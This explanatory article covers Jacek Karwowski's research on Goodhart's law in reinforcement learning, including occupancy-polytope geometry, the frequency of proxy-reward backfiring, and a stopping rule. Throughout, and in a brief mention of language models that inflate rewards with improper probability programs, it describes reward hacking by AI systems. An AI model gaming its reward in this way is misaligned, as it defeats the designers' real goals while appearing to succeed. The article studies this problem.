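# Jacek Karwowski on Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning

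## Who is Jacek Karwowski, and what problem does he study?

Jacek Karwowski is a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Oxford. He works on AI safety and the theory of programming languages, and is best known for research on what goes wrong when a machine learning system trains on an imperfect measure of success. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Designers can rarely write down a reward that captures everything they want, so the problem arises in most practical uses. In *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measured how often training on an imperfect reward eventually makes a system worse at the intended goal, traced this effect to the geometry of the decision problem, and derived a rule for stopping training before it occurs.

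### Career and other research

Karwowski studied at the University of Warsaw from 2015 to 2021, earning bachelor's degrees in mathematics and in computer science, then a master's in mathematics. His master's thesis was on the semantics (a mathematical account of what programs do) of a reversible programming language. After a year as a developer at the trading firm Xantium, he began a doctorate at Oxford in 2022 under Sam Staton, a specialist in programming language theory. His department profile, the University of Oxford's *Jacek Karwowski*, lists Luke Ong as a second supervisor. He does not appear to have finished the doctorate. His CV, whose newest entries date from March 2026, lists it as ongoing, and he calls himself a fourth-year student on his personal page.

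On the same page, Karwowski says he splits his time between AI safety and the semantics of probabilistic programming languages, in which a user writes a statistical model as a program and the computer infers the unknown quantities from data. Karwowski and seven colleagues wrote *Probabilistic Programming Interfaces for Random Graphs* (Ackerman, Freer and colleagues, 2023) for POPL 2024, a leading programming languages conference. They proved that the well-behaved implementations of a simple interface for random graphs correspond to graphons, the functions mathematicians use to describe very large random graphs.

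Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid for most of Karwowski's doctorate through a scholarship that ran from 2022 to 2025. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, now funds him through a project on writing probabilistic programs automatically. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* page lists the project among 15 grants of up to £500,000 each, with Staton, Nikolay Malkin and Younesse Kaddar as its leads. *Likelihood hacking in probabilistic program synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) combines the two halves of his research. It examines language models that inflate their reward by writing statistical programs whose probabilities do not sum to one.

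In 2023 he also worked with Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind in a training programme for alignment researchers, and the following year they published a paper on predictive models with three co-authors. A predictive model, such as a language model after its initial training, predicts what comes next in a body of data. Developers can turn it into an agent by having it take whichever action it predicts a successful agent would take. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe two ways in which this fails even when the predictions are perfect. Earlier researchers had identified the first, "auto-suggestive delusion". Suppose a model learns from the records of a stock trader who always profits because of private information. The model lacks that information, so it buys or sells at random, then treats its own purchase as evidence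 that the price is about to rise. The 2024 paper added "predictor-policy incoherence", in which the model chooses its current action as though a less competent agent would make the later choices. In the paper's card game, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners opened with a heart, so a model that imitates winners opens with a heart two times in three, even though it would have followed a diamond with two more and won. Both faults diminish when the model is retrained on the results of its own actions. In the trading example, the records now include purchases that led to losses. In the card game, every player who opens with a diamond now plays two more, and over successive rounds of retraining the chance of a diamond opening rises from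 one third to one half, then to two thirds, then to four fifths. Douglas and colleagues proved that this process converges on an optimal policy if the starting model gives every action some chance. They tested it only in small experiments and left full-scale language models to future work. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the model's average score when moving first from 0.71 to 0.83.

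The Goodhart paper came out of an earlier project, which Karwowski dates to 2022–2023. It began in Oxford AI Safety Hub Labs, a programme that gives newcomers a first research project. AI Safety Hub (2023) describes a later round in which groups of three to five people worked under a more senior safety researcher. Karwowski's group was mentored by Joar Skalse, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had already published a theory of reward hacking. The paper's six authors are Karwowski, Oliver Hayman, Xingjian Bai, Klaus Kiendlhofer, Charlie Griffin and Skalse. The team announced its results on 16 October 2023 in a post with the same title as the paper, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and the paper appeared in 2024 at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences.

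### Rewards, policies and proxies

Karwowski and colleagues introduce their problem with an example about students and exams, which this section extends to explain the vocabulary. A student has one term to learn a subject. Each evening she can work through the textbook, memorise answers to past papers, or hunt for a leaked copy of the exam. Her state is what she understands so far and how many evenings remain. Her choice each evening is her action, which changes the state with certain probabilities. An evening with the textbook usually adds some understanding, but it may add none if she is tired.

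A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of a decision problem with a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the student got there. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. For example, with ten evenings left and chapter three still unclear, the student's policy might be to open the textbook with probability 0.8 and the past papers with probability 0.2.

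A reward function R attaches a number to each action in each state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, since a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.9, a point ten evenings away is worth about 0.35 of a point tonight; at γ = 0.99 it is worth about 0.90. The value of a policy π is the discounted total that it earns on average:

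J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here s and a are the state and action at each step, and E is the average over all random outcomes. An optimal policy is one with the highest J.

The teacher wants the student to understand the subject. A reward function based on understanding would be the true reward, R0, but nobody can measure understanding directly, so the school uses marks as the proxy reward, R1. While little depends on the exam, marks track understanding fairly well, because the easiest way to get decent marks is to learn something. Once a great deal depends on it, the student spends evenings on memorised answers and leaked papers instead of the textbook, and marks keep rising while understanding stalls or falls.

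This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who formulated it in the 1970s while writing about British monetary policy. He argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Karwowski and colleagues give Goodhart's law a narrower meaning that they can test. Optimisation pressure is how hard training pushes the policy towards the proxy. Goodharting occurs when, as that pressure increases, the true reward first rises and then falls. Reward hacking is broader and covers any case in which a system raises its measured reward without achieving the intended goal. A student who cheats from the start and never studies is reward hacking but not Goodharting, because her understanding never rises. If the true reward only ever falls, the designer should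 not train on that proxy at all. If it rises first, some training is worthwhile, but it is hard to know when to stop.

### What was known before

By 2022, researchers had already collected many examples of reward hacking. In a well-known one, a boat in a racing game learned to circle endlessly, picking up bonus items, instead of finishing the course. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt had also built flawed proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. But the field lacked a theory of which proxies were dangerous.

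*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy reward function and a true one are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, they are unhackable, and raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

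Their illustration is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. Suppose the proxy rewards only a clean attic. Cleaning just the attic then scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the true values are 1 and 2, so the pair of rewards is hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe if the robot always either cleans a room or leaves it. It becomes hackable if the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, averages 0.5 on both rewards, while one that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

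Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds generally. Across the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value. The proof is shortest for an agent that can pick a policy at random at the start and then stick to it. Suppose two non-trivial rewards never disagree. Then some policy is best on both and another is worst on both, and mixtures of the two cover every value in between. Any third policy matches the mixture with weight p on the first reward and the mixture with weight q on the second. If p and q differed, a mixture with a weight halfway between them would beat the third policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, which contradicts the assumption. So p equals q for every policy, and the two rewards produce the same ranking. The result also holds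 for ordinary policies, which look only at the current state, and for sets restricted to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy. Safe and useful proxies exist when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, as the cleaning robot did before it could toss coins.

The theorem is strong because the definition of hackability is strict, and Skalse and colleagues admit that the definition may be too strict. One pair of misranked policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never come near either policy. For example, a dishwashing reward counts as hackable partly because some conceivable policy washes no dishes but solves climate change. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they leave open whether a hackable proxy might be safe under limited optimisation.

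Evidence on limited optimisation came from language models. Developers often train these against a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how real quality changes as a model trains harder against such a predictor. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the score the gold model gave it.

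The gold score rose and then fell as the trained model's outputs moved further from those of the original. Gao and colleagues measured this distance as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When they optimised by drawing n answers and keeping the one that the proxy rated highest, the gold score followed d(α − βd). With reinforcement learning, it followed d(α − β log d). The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, so a larger β means an earlier peak and a faster decline. The researchers chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data made the decline milder. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance.

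A calculation in the paper helps narrow down why the gold reward fell. It assumes that the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, with the gold reward normally distributed and the noise either normal or very small. Part of any gain on the proxy is then noise, so each extra point of proxy raises the expected gold reward by only Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)), or half a point if the variances are equal. Because this fraction is always positive, noise of this kind can't make the expected gold reward fall. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed must therefore have another cause, which their formulas don't identify, although they do describe the shape of the fall.

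Skalse and colleagues had shown that a harmful step almost always exists among the possible policies, but not whether training would lead to it. Gao and colleagues had observed such steps during training, but only in one kind of system, and they had not identified a mechanism. In a post about their paper, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski's team note that most of the catalogued examples record only that a system found a hack during training, not how the true reward changed as optimization pressure increased. The team set out to measure and explain that change across many kinds of decision problem. They used small simulated MDPs because the experimenter writes both reward functions and can therefore compute the true reward at every level of pressure, which is impossible in the cases that designers worry about most.

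## How often does optimising a proxy reward backfire, and why?

To count how often optimising a proxy backfires, Karwowski's team first had to measure how hard an optimiser pushes a policy towards the proxy reward and how much true reward the policy loses as a result.

### Measuring pressure and loss

Karwowski and colleagues build randomness into each policy, using a number α to set the amount, and define optimisation pressure as λ = e^(−α). When α is very large, λ is close to 0 and the policy picks actions at random. As α shrinks to 0, λ rises to 1 and the policy becomes the best one for the proxy.

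They turn α into a policy in two ways. The first, maximal causal entropy, adds a bonus for unpredictability, so that the policy maximises the discounted total of

R1(s, a) + αH(π(s))

where H is the Shannon entropy of the action probabilities in state s, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The second, Boltzmann rationality, starts from Q\*(s, a), the discounted proxy reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. The policy then takes each action with probability proportional to e^(Q\*(s, a)/α). Suppose the Q\* values of two actions differ by 1. The policy takes the better action 61% of the time at λ = 0.1, 73% of the time at λ = 0.37, and more than 99.99% of the time at λ = 0.9.

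In both cases the team used value iteration, a standard algorithm that finds optimal values by repeated updating, and ran it from scratch for each value of λ. Pressure is therefore not the same as training time, and the points on a curve of true reward against λ are separately computed policies rather than stages of one training run.

The loss is the normalised drop height (NDH). The team rescale each reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, and then take

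NDH = max over λ of J₀(π_λ) − J₀(π₁)

where J₀ is the true reward that a policy earns and π_λ is the policy at pressure λ. If the true reward climbs to 0.80 and ends at 0.65, the NDH is 0.15. If it is highest at full pressure, the NDH is 0. The measure has one quirk. It is also positive when the true reward falls from the very start, which is not Goodharting, though the geometry below suggests that this is rare unless the proxy is very poor. The team tried four more elaborate measures as well, found that all five were highly correlated, and kept the simplest.

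### The experiment

The team tested four kinds of environment:

- Gridworld is a square grid in which the agent moves in four directions or waits, and two opposite corners end the episode.
- Cliff is a grid whose bottom row is a cliff. Any move next to the edge has a 50% chance of ending in a fall.
- RandomMDP has random transition probabilities, between 2 and 512 states, and two to four actions.
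- TreeMDP is a branching tree. Half of its final nodes end the episode and the other half lead back to the root.

They drew the rewards at random too. In most environments, states that end the episode gave a reward between 0 and 1, and all others gave a penalty between 0 and 1. Falling off the cliff carried a penalty of up to 5. In one variant of the grid, a random path between the two corners had no penalty. The team then set a random share of the values, from 10% to 90%, to zero and varied the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.99.

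To get a proxy they drew a second reward function, R′, in the same way and blended it with the true one:

R_t = (1 − t)R0 + tR′

As t rises from 0 to 1, the proxy changes from the true reward to an unrelated random draw. If a state's true reward is −0.2 and its reward in the second draw is −0.8, its proxy reward at t = 0.25 is −0.35. Two random vectors with many entries are usually close to perpendicular, so varying t produces proxies at many distances from the true reward. For perpendicular vectors of equal length, the angle between the proxy and the true reward is 18° at t = 0.25, 45° at t = 0.5, and 72° at t = 0.75.

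True reward dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. Karwowski and colleagues fairly describe Goodharting as "common (albeit not universal)" on this evidence, but the claim in their introduction that it occurs "with high probability" overstates a rate of about one in five.

The figure depends on the sample, so the same rate should not be expected elsewhere. Random MDPs supplied about 35% of the points and trees about 13%, and a different mixture would probably have changed the percentage. A different spread of blends would probably have changed it too, since using only values of t below 0.25 would have tested only fairly good proxies. The count also includes every drop, however small, and small drops were much more common than large ones. The points are also not independent, because each run tested ten proxies on the same decision problem.

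The team ran further experiments on random MDPs, changing one property at a time, to find out what makes a drop worse. The table gives each property's correlation with NDH. The projected angle, defined exactly in the next part, measures how far the proxy is from the true reward.

| Property | Correlation with NDH (r) |
|---|---|
| Projected angle between proxy and true reward | 0.29 |
| Sparsity of the reward | −0.09 |
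| Discount factor | 0.07 |
| Number of actions | −0.06 |
| Entropy of the transitions | 0.03 |
| Number of states | −0.01 (not significant) |

These relationships are weak. The angle accounts for about 8% of the variation in NDH, and no other factor accounts for even 1%. On the fitted line, the average NDH is zero at an angle of 19° and 0.03 at a right angle. Going from 2 actions to 16 lowers the fitted NDH by about 0.0015, although the team describe the effect of the number of actions as surprisingly significant. The true reward also tends to peak earlier the further the proxy is from it, and this correlation is stronger (r = −0.34).

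The number of states made no detectable difference, even when the team repeated the test with larger environments. They take this as a sign that the problem will persist at realistic scale, but that is an extrapolation, since all of these environments were small enough to solve by value iteration.

### Policies as points in a polytope

The value of a policy is a complicated function of its action probabilities, because a change in one state alters which states come up later. It is a much simpler function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. The occupancy measure records exactly that:

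η(s, a) = Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

In a simplified version of the exam example, the student's state never changes, and each evening she reads the textbook with probability 0.5, memorises past papers with probability 0.3, or idles with probability 0.2. At γ = 0.9 the discounted number of evenings is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so her occupancy measure η is (5, 3, 2). If an evening of reading adds 3 units of understanding, memorising adds 1 and idling adds 0, her discounted total is 5 × 3 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 18. The same calculation works in any MDP, where J(π) is the dot product η·R of the occupancy measure and the rewards. Dividing each entry of η by the total for its state recovers the policy in every state it visits.

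A list of numbers is a possible occupancy measure exactly when no entry is negative and, for each state, the discounted frequency of acting there equals the chance of starting there plus γ times the discounted frequency of moving there. These conditions are linear, so the possible occupancy measures fill a convex region with flat sides, the occupancy polytope Ω. It has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and its corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. For the student, Ω is a triangle whose corners are "always textbook", "always past papers" and "always idle". A point η lies on a side of Ω when some entry is zero, meaning the policy never takes some action in some state.

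To compare two rewards, Karwowski and colleagues first remove any part of each reward vector that is perpendicular to Ω, because that part adds the same amount to the value of every policy. For example, giving the student one extra unit of reward every evening, whatever she does, adds 10 to the value of every policy and doesn't change her decisions. They remove this part by projecting both rewards onto the directions in which policies can differ, then measure the angle θ between the results. At θ = 0° the two rewards rank all policies identically, and at 180° they rank them in opposite orders. If the marks for an evening of textbook, past papers or idling are 2, 3 and 0, the angle between marks and understanding after projection is 60°.

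### What happens at a boundary

An optimiser that moves through Ω by steepest ascent always takes the permitted direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. In the interior of Ω every direction is permitted, so the optimiser moves in a straight line along the projected proxy reward. If the projected rewards have length 1, each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy reward and cos θ to the true reward, so both rise when θ is below 90°.

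The line eventually reaches a side of Ω. The optimiser cannot cross it, so it drops the part of its direction that points outwards and continues along the side. This new direction still raises the proxy reward, but it may lower the true reward.

For example, the student starts by dividing her evenings equally among the textbook, past papers and idling. Steepest ascent on marks first moves time from idling, mostly to past papers and a little to the textbook. When no idling is left, her occupancy measure is (4, 6, 0), and her discounted understanding has risen from 13.3 to 18. After that, she can gain marks only by replacing the textbook with past papers, until she does nothing but past papers and has 30 marks and 10 units of understanding. On the scale from 0 to 1, the true reward rises from 0.44 to 0.60, then falls by 0.27 to 0.33.

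The policies in the experiment follow a rounder path than this. Below full pressure, they give every action some probability, so they approach the sides of Ω without touching them. In the student's case, the two training methods give the same policies. True reward peaks at 0.51, then falls by 0.18.

Under steepest ascent, the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance never increases from one straight segment to the next (Proposition 3 of the paper). The student gains 2.16 marks per unit on the first segment and 0.71 on the second. To prove the proposition by contradiction, suppose a segment were steeper than the one before it. Because Ω is convex, it contains the straight line from the start of the earlier segment to the end of the later one. This line gives the same total gain over an equal or shorter distance, so it is steeper on average than the earlier segment, and the optimiser would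 have taken it instead.

Proposition 3 implies that, on later segments, a smaller error in the proxy can be enough to make true reward fall. Let φ be the angle between the proxy and the boundary's normal, the direction that points straight out through the boundary. (Where several sides meet, the part of the proxy direction that they block replaces the normal.) Movement along the boundary then makes an angle of 90° − φ with the proxy, and so an angle of at most θ + (90° − φ) with the true reward. True reward falls only if that second angle is more than 90°, which requires θ > φ. Since the gain per unit is proportional to sin φ, Proposition 3 implies that φ shrinks or stays the same at each turn.

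The condition is necessary but not sufficient, as a two-dimensional example shows. The proxy points at 0° and the boundary's normal at 20°, so movement along the boundary is at −70° and gains 0.34 proxy reward per unit moved. The table shows what happens to three possible true rewards, all of length 1.

| Direction of true reward | Gain per unit before the boundary | Gain per unit along the boundary |
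|---|---|---|
| +30° | 0.87 | −0.17 |
| +15° | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| −30° | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The reward at +15° is safe because its angle to the proxy is less than 20°. The rewards at +30° and −30° are equally far from the proxy, but the one at +30° falls while the one at −30° keeps rising almost as fast as before. The projected angle measures the size of the proxy's error but not its direction, which helps to explain why it predicted NDH so weakly in the experiment. The size of the drop also depends on the length of the path. A true reward at +30° loses everything it gained only if the optimiser travels about five units along the boundary for every unit it travelled in the interior.

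The paper includes a small example with two states, two actions, a true reward R0 and two proxies, R1 and R2. Training on R2 produces Goodharting. According to the text, R1 is further from R0 than R2 is, but the reward tables show the reverse. R1 is the midpoint between R0 and R2, up to rounding, and the angles to R0 before projection are about 10° for R1 and 22° for R2. The tables fit the explanation better, because in them the more distant proxy backfires.

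Ω has only two dimensions here, so the team could draw the paths. Once the proxy is far enough from R0, its optimal policy jumps from one corner of Ω to another. Many imperfect proxies are too close to R0 for this to happen. If the best policy for the proxy is also the best for the true reward, the NDH is zero, which probably explains many of the runs without a drop.

### Two objections from Alex Turner

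Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, commented on the forum post in which Karwowski and colleagues announced their results. He welcomed the geometric view and thought that theorists had neglected it, but he doubted that it was a complete account. Turner (2022) had used closely related vectors in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* to prove that, in a range of decision problems, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open.

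Turner first objected to the assumption that both rewards are drawn at random, which he called "extremely dubious" because nobody chooses a reward function that way. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a theory built on this assumption predicts Goodharting almost by default.

Most of the blended proxies contain a share of the true reward, so the experiment covers good proxies as well as nearly perpendicular ones, and the 19.3% comes from the whole range. The mechanism doesn't depend on randomness, as the student's case shows. But the error in each blend is still random, and whether true reward falls depends on the error's direction. Real errors have causes, and a proxy may overvalue exactly what an optimiser will turn to, as marks overvalue memorised answers. Proxies with errors of this kind could backfire much more often than one time in five, though the rate would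 be lower if the errors lay in harmless directions. An experiment with random blends can't show which kind of error is typical.

Turner's second objection is that reinforcement learning on language models is "probably extremely dissimilar" from direct ascent in Ω, so the result does not carry over as it stands. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to roughly follow steepest ascent, because they resemble gradient methods, but they do not prove it. Training a language model adjusts weights that all its states share, so a change that improves the response to one prompt alters the responses to others, and the steepest direction for the weights need not be the steepest in Ω.

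Some of the theory still holds despite this. In any finite MDP the return is still η·R, and an optimiser that reaches the proxy's maximum still gets whatever true reward is there. The account of the path it takes no longer follows, including Proposition 3 and the claim that the danger grows with each turn. Gao and colleagues found that true quality rises and then falls in language models, but the shape of that curve is not evidence that the boundaries of Ω cause it.

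## Can training be stopped before the true reward falls?

A designer who can measure only the proxy reward cannot see when the true reward peaks. Karwowski and colleagues show that she can still stop training in time if she knows θ, an upper bound on the projected angle between the proxy and the true reward, which measures how much they differ. Any reward function within that angle of the proxy could be the true one, so training is safe as long as no step lowers the return under any of them.

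### The stopping rule

Suppose a training step changes the policy from A to B. According to Theorem 1 of the paper, at least one candidate falls exactly when

(J₁(B) − J₁(A)) / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin θ · ‖MR1‖

where J₁ is the value of a policy under the proxy. The left-hand side is the proxy reward gained per unit of movement through the occupancy polytope Ω. On the right, ‖MR1‖ is the length of the projected proxy, which is the largest gain per unit that any movement can achieve.

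The proof adds angles, as in the earlier argument about boundaries. If the movement is at an angle β to the proxy, the proxy return rises by cos β · ‖MR1‖ per unit of movement, and the least favourable candidate for the true reward is at an angle β + θ to the movement. The return under that candidate falls if β + θ is more than 90°, or equivalently if cos β is less than sin θ.

Corollary 1 turns the theorem into a stopping rule, under which training ends before the first step that gains less than sin θ · ‖MR1‖ per unit of movement. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the proxy has length 1 and movement along the boundary gains 0.34 per unit. If the proxy may be up to 30° from the true reward, the threshold is sin 30° = 0.50, so training stops at the boundary. If it is at most 15° away, the threshold is 0.26 and training continues.

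For the student, θ is 60° and the projected marks have length 2.16, so the threshold is 1.87 marks per unit. Her second segment gains only 0.71 marks per unit, so the rule stops her when she has given up idling and her true reward is at its peak.

The paper contains two mistakes that affect anyone using the rule. It states Theorem 1 for angles up to 180°, but the theorem holds only up to 90°. Beyond that, sin θ shrinks again, so the test gets easier to pass as the proxy gets worse. At θ = 120°, a step at 20° to the proxy passes (0.94 against a threshold of 0.87), although a candidate true reward 140° from the step would fall. The printed pseudocode also reverses the corollary's inequality. It continues while the gain is at or below the threshold, so it would normally halt at the start, when the gain is highest.

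Karwowski and colleagues call the stopping point optimal because it is supposed to have the highest worst-case true reward, across the candidates, of any policy on the training path. If true reward means the gain over the starting policy, this is correct when steepest ascent stops at the first boundary, as it does for the student. After several turns it can be wrong, because the candidate that would fall on the next step may not be the one with the lowest value. The worst case could then keep improving for a while if training continued. A weaker claim that always holds for steepest ascent is that, once the rule stops training, every other policy in Ω is worse than the current one for at least one candidate. This is because Ω is convex, so every other policy lies in a straight line along some permitted direction, and the rule stops only when even the best permitted direction fails its test.

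### Other ways to use the bound

Proposition 4 drops the training path and looks for the policy with the best worst case among all policies. It splits the projected occupancy measure into a part along the proxy and a part at right angles to it. The best policy maximises

J₁(π) − tan θ · ‖MR1‖ · (length of the part at right angles)

The penalty is needed because the least favourable candidate always leans away from any sideways movement. One unit sideways cancels 0.27 units of forward movement at θ = 15°, 0.58 at 30° and 1.73 at 60°. The penalised function has no local peaks other than the global one, so a standard optimiser can find it. The printed proof calls the function convex, but it is concave, as the argument requires. For the student, the method selects the same policy as the stopping rule. The two can select different policies when the training path turns before it stops. The paper's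 experiments cover only the stopping rule.

A designer who reaches the threshold could also improve the proxy and continue training. An appendix to the paper describes an algorithm that does this with an "oracle", a source of information about the true reward meant to be used sparingly. The algorithm starts with a random reward as its proxy and θ = 90°, and queries the oracle only when the next step might lower the true reward. Each query gives it a better proxy and a smaller θ. Since θ shrinks towards zero, the algorithm eventually accepts any step that would raise the true reward.

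According to Proposition 6, this algorithm ends at the best policy for the true reward. The argument has a gap, because the printed algorithm stops as soon as it can't improve the policy on the current proxy, and that policy may be best only for that proxy. To fix this, the algorithm would have to keep querying the oracle until no permitted direction could raise the true reward. The paper includes no test of the algorithm.

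Proposition 5 offers a limit on how far a policy trained by steepest ascent can fall short of the best one. If both projected rewards have length 1, the claim is that

shortfall ≤ diameter(Ω) − ‖η_n − η_0‖ · cos θ

where the diameter is the greatest distance between two points of Ω, and η_0 and η_n are the first and last occupancy measures. The proof counts all movement as though it ran along the proxy, which is true only of the first straight segment. After a turn, the true reward may gain less than cos θ per unit or even drop, and the bound can then fail.

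For example, suppose Ω in the two-dimensional case is a thin strip of length L beside the boundary, and training moves along almost all of it. A true reward at +30° falls by 0.17 per unit of length, so training ends about 0.17L below the best policy, which is more than the formula's maximum of L − 0.87L = 0.13L. Where the bound holds, it can be too loose to help. After the student's first segment, the bound on her shortfall is 25.9 units of understanding on a scale from 0 to 30, while her actual shortfall is 12.

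### The test

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule on the random decision problems from their earlier experiment. Exact steepest ascent was infeasible there because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. They therefore applied the rule to the policies that maximal causal entropy and Boltzmann rationality produce as optimisation pressure rises. They ran exact steepest ascent only on a problem with three states and two actions, using five proxies. Training ran to the end on two proxies, and the rule stopped it on two others as soon as the gain fell below the threshold.

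In the large experiment, the rule prevented Goodharting in every case, though numerical errors removed 320 of the 30,400 data points. This result is mainly a check that the theorem holds when the optimiser only approximates steepest ascent. The team also set the threshold from the true angle, which a designer would not know in practice.

Stopping early lost a lot of true reward. The table shows the percentage lost with maximal causal entropy. The mean losses with Boltzmann rationality were within about two percentage points of these.

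| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss | Middle half of results | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 44% | 44% | 13% to 72% | −14% |
| Gridworld with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% | 8% to 70% | −62% |
| Gridworld | 29% | 21% | 4% to 46% | −21% |
| TreeMDP | 20% | 10% | 0% to 36% | −49% |
| RandomMDP | 10% | 0.1% | 0% to 15% | −43% |

Across all environments and both methods, the average loss was 26%. In some cases in each environment, stopping early lost practically all of the true reward. A negative loss means that training at full pressure would have gone past the peak and ended with less true reward than the stopped policy had.

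Even where Goodharting would have occurred, most cases showed no such gain. In the team's linear fit to those cases, the loss from stopping early is 39% for the smallest drops and reaches zero only at a normalised drop height (NDH) of about 0.21. Most drops were much smaller than that. So a designer who cared only about the final true reward would, on average, have done better to train to the end and accept the drop.

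The losses are large because the rule guards against the worst candidate, however unlikely. In the two-dimensional example with θ = 30°, continuing along the boundary would lower the candidates between +20° and +30° but raise those between −30° and +20°, which make up five sixths of the range. The imbalance is greater in many dimensions, where a random error rarely points in the harmful direction. If θ is 45° and the movement is at 60° to the proxy, the worst candidate loses 0.26 per unit, but a candidate whose error is at right angles to the harmful direction gains 0.35.

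The random proxies in this experiment therefore put the rule at a disadvantage. It might do better against proxies whose errors lie in the harmful direction, since the true reward would then be close to the worst candidate. The team also found smaller losses when θ was small. They recommend early stopping mainly when avoiding Goodharting is essential, which is reasonable given these numbers.

### What a designer would need to know

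The hardest requirement to meet is a valid θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that a designer who learned the proxy from data might estimate θ from the learning algorithm and the amount of data. If she has expensive access to the true reward, for example through expert judgement, she could estimate the angle directly. Overestimating the angle is safer because training then stops sooner than necessary but the true reward does not fall, whereas an underestimate may let the true reward fall as far as it would without the rule.

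The rule is also safe with optimisers whose gain per unit sometimes rises from one step to the next, which never happens under steepest ascent. With these optimisers, training may stop at a poor point, but every step before that point has passed the test.

The designer also needs the occupancy measure of each policy she compares. She can estimate it by running the policy many times and counting what happens, but this is slow and noisy. The noise is a serious problem because the test divides one small difference by another. Alternatively, she can solve a system of linear equations, though in a large environment she would have to approximate the solution.

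Projecting the proxy is expensive too, since the exact formula inverts a matrix with a row and a column for every state. The team designed a cheaper method but did not implement it. It relies on the fact that projection removes exactly those rewards that can be written as

E[γφ(s′)] − φ(s)

where φ gives each state a number and s′ is the next state. The method would adjust φ until nothing of this form was left in the proxy.

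Even with all this information, the guarantee covers only the average true reward. A policy whose training stopped early usually still chooses some actions at random, so a single episode can go badly. Occasional random moves may be unacceptable near a cliff edge, for instance, whatever the average is.

### Objections from readers

When Karwowski and colleagues announced their results on the Alignment Forum, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that a bound on the angle assumes away the real problem. If a proxy is within ε of the true value everywhere, the policy that maximises the proxy has a true value within 2ε of the best possible, because at worst the proxy is ε too low for the best policy and ε too high for the chosen one. Serious failures therefore require a proxy that is badly wrong somewhere. Wentworth's examples were a British bounty on dead snakes, which led people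 to farm snakes, and Soviet nail factories that met their quotas with huge numbers of tiny, useless nails. In both cases, the proxy had worked only for the way people behaved before anyone optimised for it.

A co-author replied that such proxies only look close to the true reward. People judge closeness by the states and actions that current policies produce, but the projected angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, including those nobody has tried. By that measure, the bounty was a poor proxy from the start.

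To illustrate the reply with invented numbers, suppose a day spent hunting wild snakes is truly worth 1, and a day spent farming snakes or idling is worth 0. The bounty pays 1 for a day of hunting, 2 for a day of farming and nothing for idling. As long as nobody farms, the bounty and the true reward agree perfectly. But over all three activities, the projected angle between the two rewards is 90°.

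If people start by dividing their time equally, steepest ascent on the bounty first moves their idle time into farming, which leaves the true reward unchanged. It then moves their hunting time into farming, and the true reward falls to zero. With θ = 90°, the rule stops training before anyone gives up hunting. An official who had watched only hunters would have set θ close to 0° and let training run to the end.

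The reply shows that the theorem does cover Wentworth's cases. But covering them makes θ much harder to estimate, because the designer has to know how the proxy compares with the true reward for behaviour she has never observed. The same author acknowledged that many of the quantities are hard to approximate, and thought the results were most useful for training methods that keep re-estimating the distance, like the oracle algorithm.

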